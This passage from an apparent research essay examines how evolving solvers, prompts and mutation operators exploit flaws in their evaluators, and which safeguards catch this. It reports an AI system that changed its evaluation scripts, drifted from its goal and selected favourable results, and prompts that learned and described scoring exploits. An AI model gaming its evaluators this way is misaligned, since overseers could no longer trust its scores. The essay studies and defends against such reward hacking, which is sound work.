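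The basic instructions for writing solvers stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show what happens when operators and objectives evolve together. In such a system, a flawed objective could reward operators that exploit it, and their solutions could then influence which new objectives the model writes.

### What safeguards can detect

Private tests can reveal solutions that suit the public tests but fail on new cases. However, they miss any flaw that the public and private tests share. In the hyperagents' paper-review task, the private test consists of real acceptance decisions for other papers, so a program that has learned the reviewers' biases will do well on both tests.

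Testing on a different kind of case reveals more. Solver 340 was developed on formulas the researchers had built around a hidden solution. On new formulas of that kind with 1,810 variables, it needed about 1/25 as many steps as a tuned version of the starting solver. But on formulas without a hidden solution, with 640 variables, it needed 74% more steps.

Evaluators can overfit as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A private test of the solutions would not reveal this overfitting if the same judge scored it, so people need to label some of the new cases.

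Keeping the evaluator outside the editable code prevents the search from changing how it is scored. In early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra saw their system change evaluation scripts, drift from its goal and select favourable results. A fixed evaluator also keeps scores comparable throughout a run. However, candidates can still exploit flaws already in the evaluator, and if nobody can correct it during a long run, the search has more time to find them.

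Reading the evolved text can expose some exploits before they do much harm. A research summary from MATS, a training programme in AI safety, describes running GEPA on tasks with exploitable scores. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those descriptions made the model behave better while keeping the legitimate gains. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* explains that because GEPA changes only the prompt, anything it learns should be written there.

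Reading prompts to find exploits works less well for mutation-prompts, which affect answers only through the task-prompts they produce. "Make the instruction sound more authoritative" does not mention a judge's weakness, even if that weakness is why the instruction spread. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that people can inspect a prompt but may struggle to predict what a small change in it will do. Some evolved text, such as Promptbreeder's winning "SOLUTION" prompt, gives a reader almost nothing to assess. If a reader finds a bad mutation-prompt, deleting it leaves the exploit in the solutions it has already produced, so the designer has to check those too.

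Testing an evolved operator on unrelated tasks, as in the hyperagents' transfer to maths grading, can show whether it does more than exploit the quirks of a single evaluator. But an operator that exploits quirks shared by language-model judges could score well on any task with a similar judge, so the new task also needs a different kind of evaluator.

The test with saved operators proposed earlier could also check the argument about inherited exploits, if the evaluator had a known, harmless flaw. Researchers would use the evolved and seed operators to rewrite parents that do not contain the exploit, then count how many children exploit the flaw. If the true rates were 5% for the seed operator and 20% for an evolved one, about 75 children from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also test operators from runs where winners were chosen at random, to see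 whether selection had favoured the exploit or the model had drifted towards it without selection.
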